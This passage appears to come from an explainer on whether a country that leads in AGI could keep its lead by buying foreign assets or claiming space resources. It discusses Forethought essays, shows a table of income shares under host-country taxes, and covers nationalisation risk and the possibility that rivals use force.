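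No court could force a dominant country to comply, and any party can leave the treaty with a year's notice. But Forethought argues that if exclusive claims clearly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could.

### Buying the rest of the world

A leader could also use its temporary wealth to buy land, mines and factories abroad. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, Davidson assumes that the world's physical capital is worth four times its yearly output. At that ratio, buying all the physical capital abroad would take 12 years' output for a country with 25% of world output, but less than six months' output for a country with 90%. However, foreign owners who expected their economies to catch up would ask for far more than their assets were worth at the time.

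As with the American-owned plant in Germany, these purchases would preserve the leader's income but not its share of output. Gross national income, unlike GDP, includes the profits that a country's residents earn abroad. Suppose the followers have caught up and the leader has fallen back to 25% of world output, but its residents own 80% of the productive assets in other countries. Suppose also that machines do all the work, so all income goes to the owners of assets, apart from what governments take.

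| Host countries' tax on foreign owners' profits | Leader's share of world output | Leader's share of world income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 85% |
| 30% | 25% | 67% |
| 50% | 25% | 55% |
| 100%, or nationalisation | 25% | 25% |

The leader would also have to buy assets that hold their value. Shulman expects old machines and buildings to lose value relative to natural resources once machines can make more machines cheaply. Factories bought during the boom might be worth little by the end, whereas land, minerals and rights to energy would still be scarce. Other governments can keep the leader from owning these by screening purchases, limiting foreign ownership of land or granting leases instead of selling.

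After a sale, a host government could tax the profits, stop them from leaving the country or nationalise the assets. Governments usually hesitate to do this because it scares off new investment. They would have less to lose once growth had stopped, and foreign owners can't move land or mineral deposits.

In the comments on the Forethought essay, Davidson says he thinks other countries could spend the tax revenue on advanced AI and machines, and so reach space themselves. Kokotajlo replies that the leader would keep its best technology and refuse to sell anything that would let other countries compete in space. If so, those countries could be rich on Earth but own almost nothing in space.

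### If rivals use force

Davidson explicitly sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop a leader from pulling ahead. But countries have often relied on force to keep property abroad. When Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company in 1956, Britain and France invaded with Israel, then withdrew under American pressure. A leader whose foreign assets were at risk might likewise have to fight for them or lose them.

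Claims in space could provoke an attack even earlier. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that rivals might threaten war, withhold essential chipmaking parts or carry out military strikes to stop the first country with AGI from dominating them. Their reason to act would be strongest before the leader had secured the solar system's resources, while its space industry still depended on launch sites that missiles could reach. The leader could reduce this danger by guaranteeing its rivals a share of those resources, but a larger share for them would mean a smaller permanent lead.
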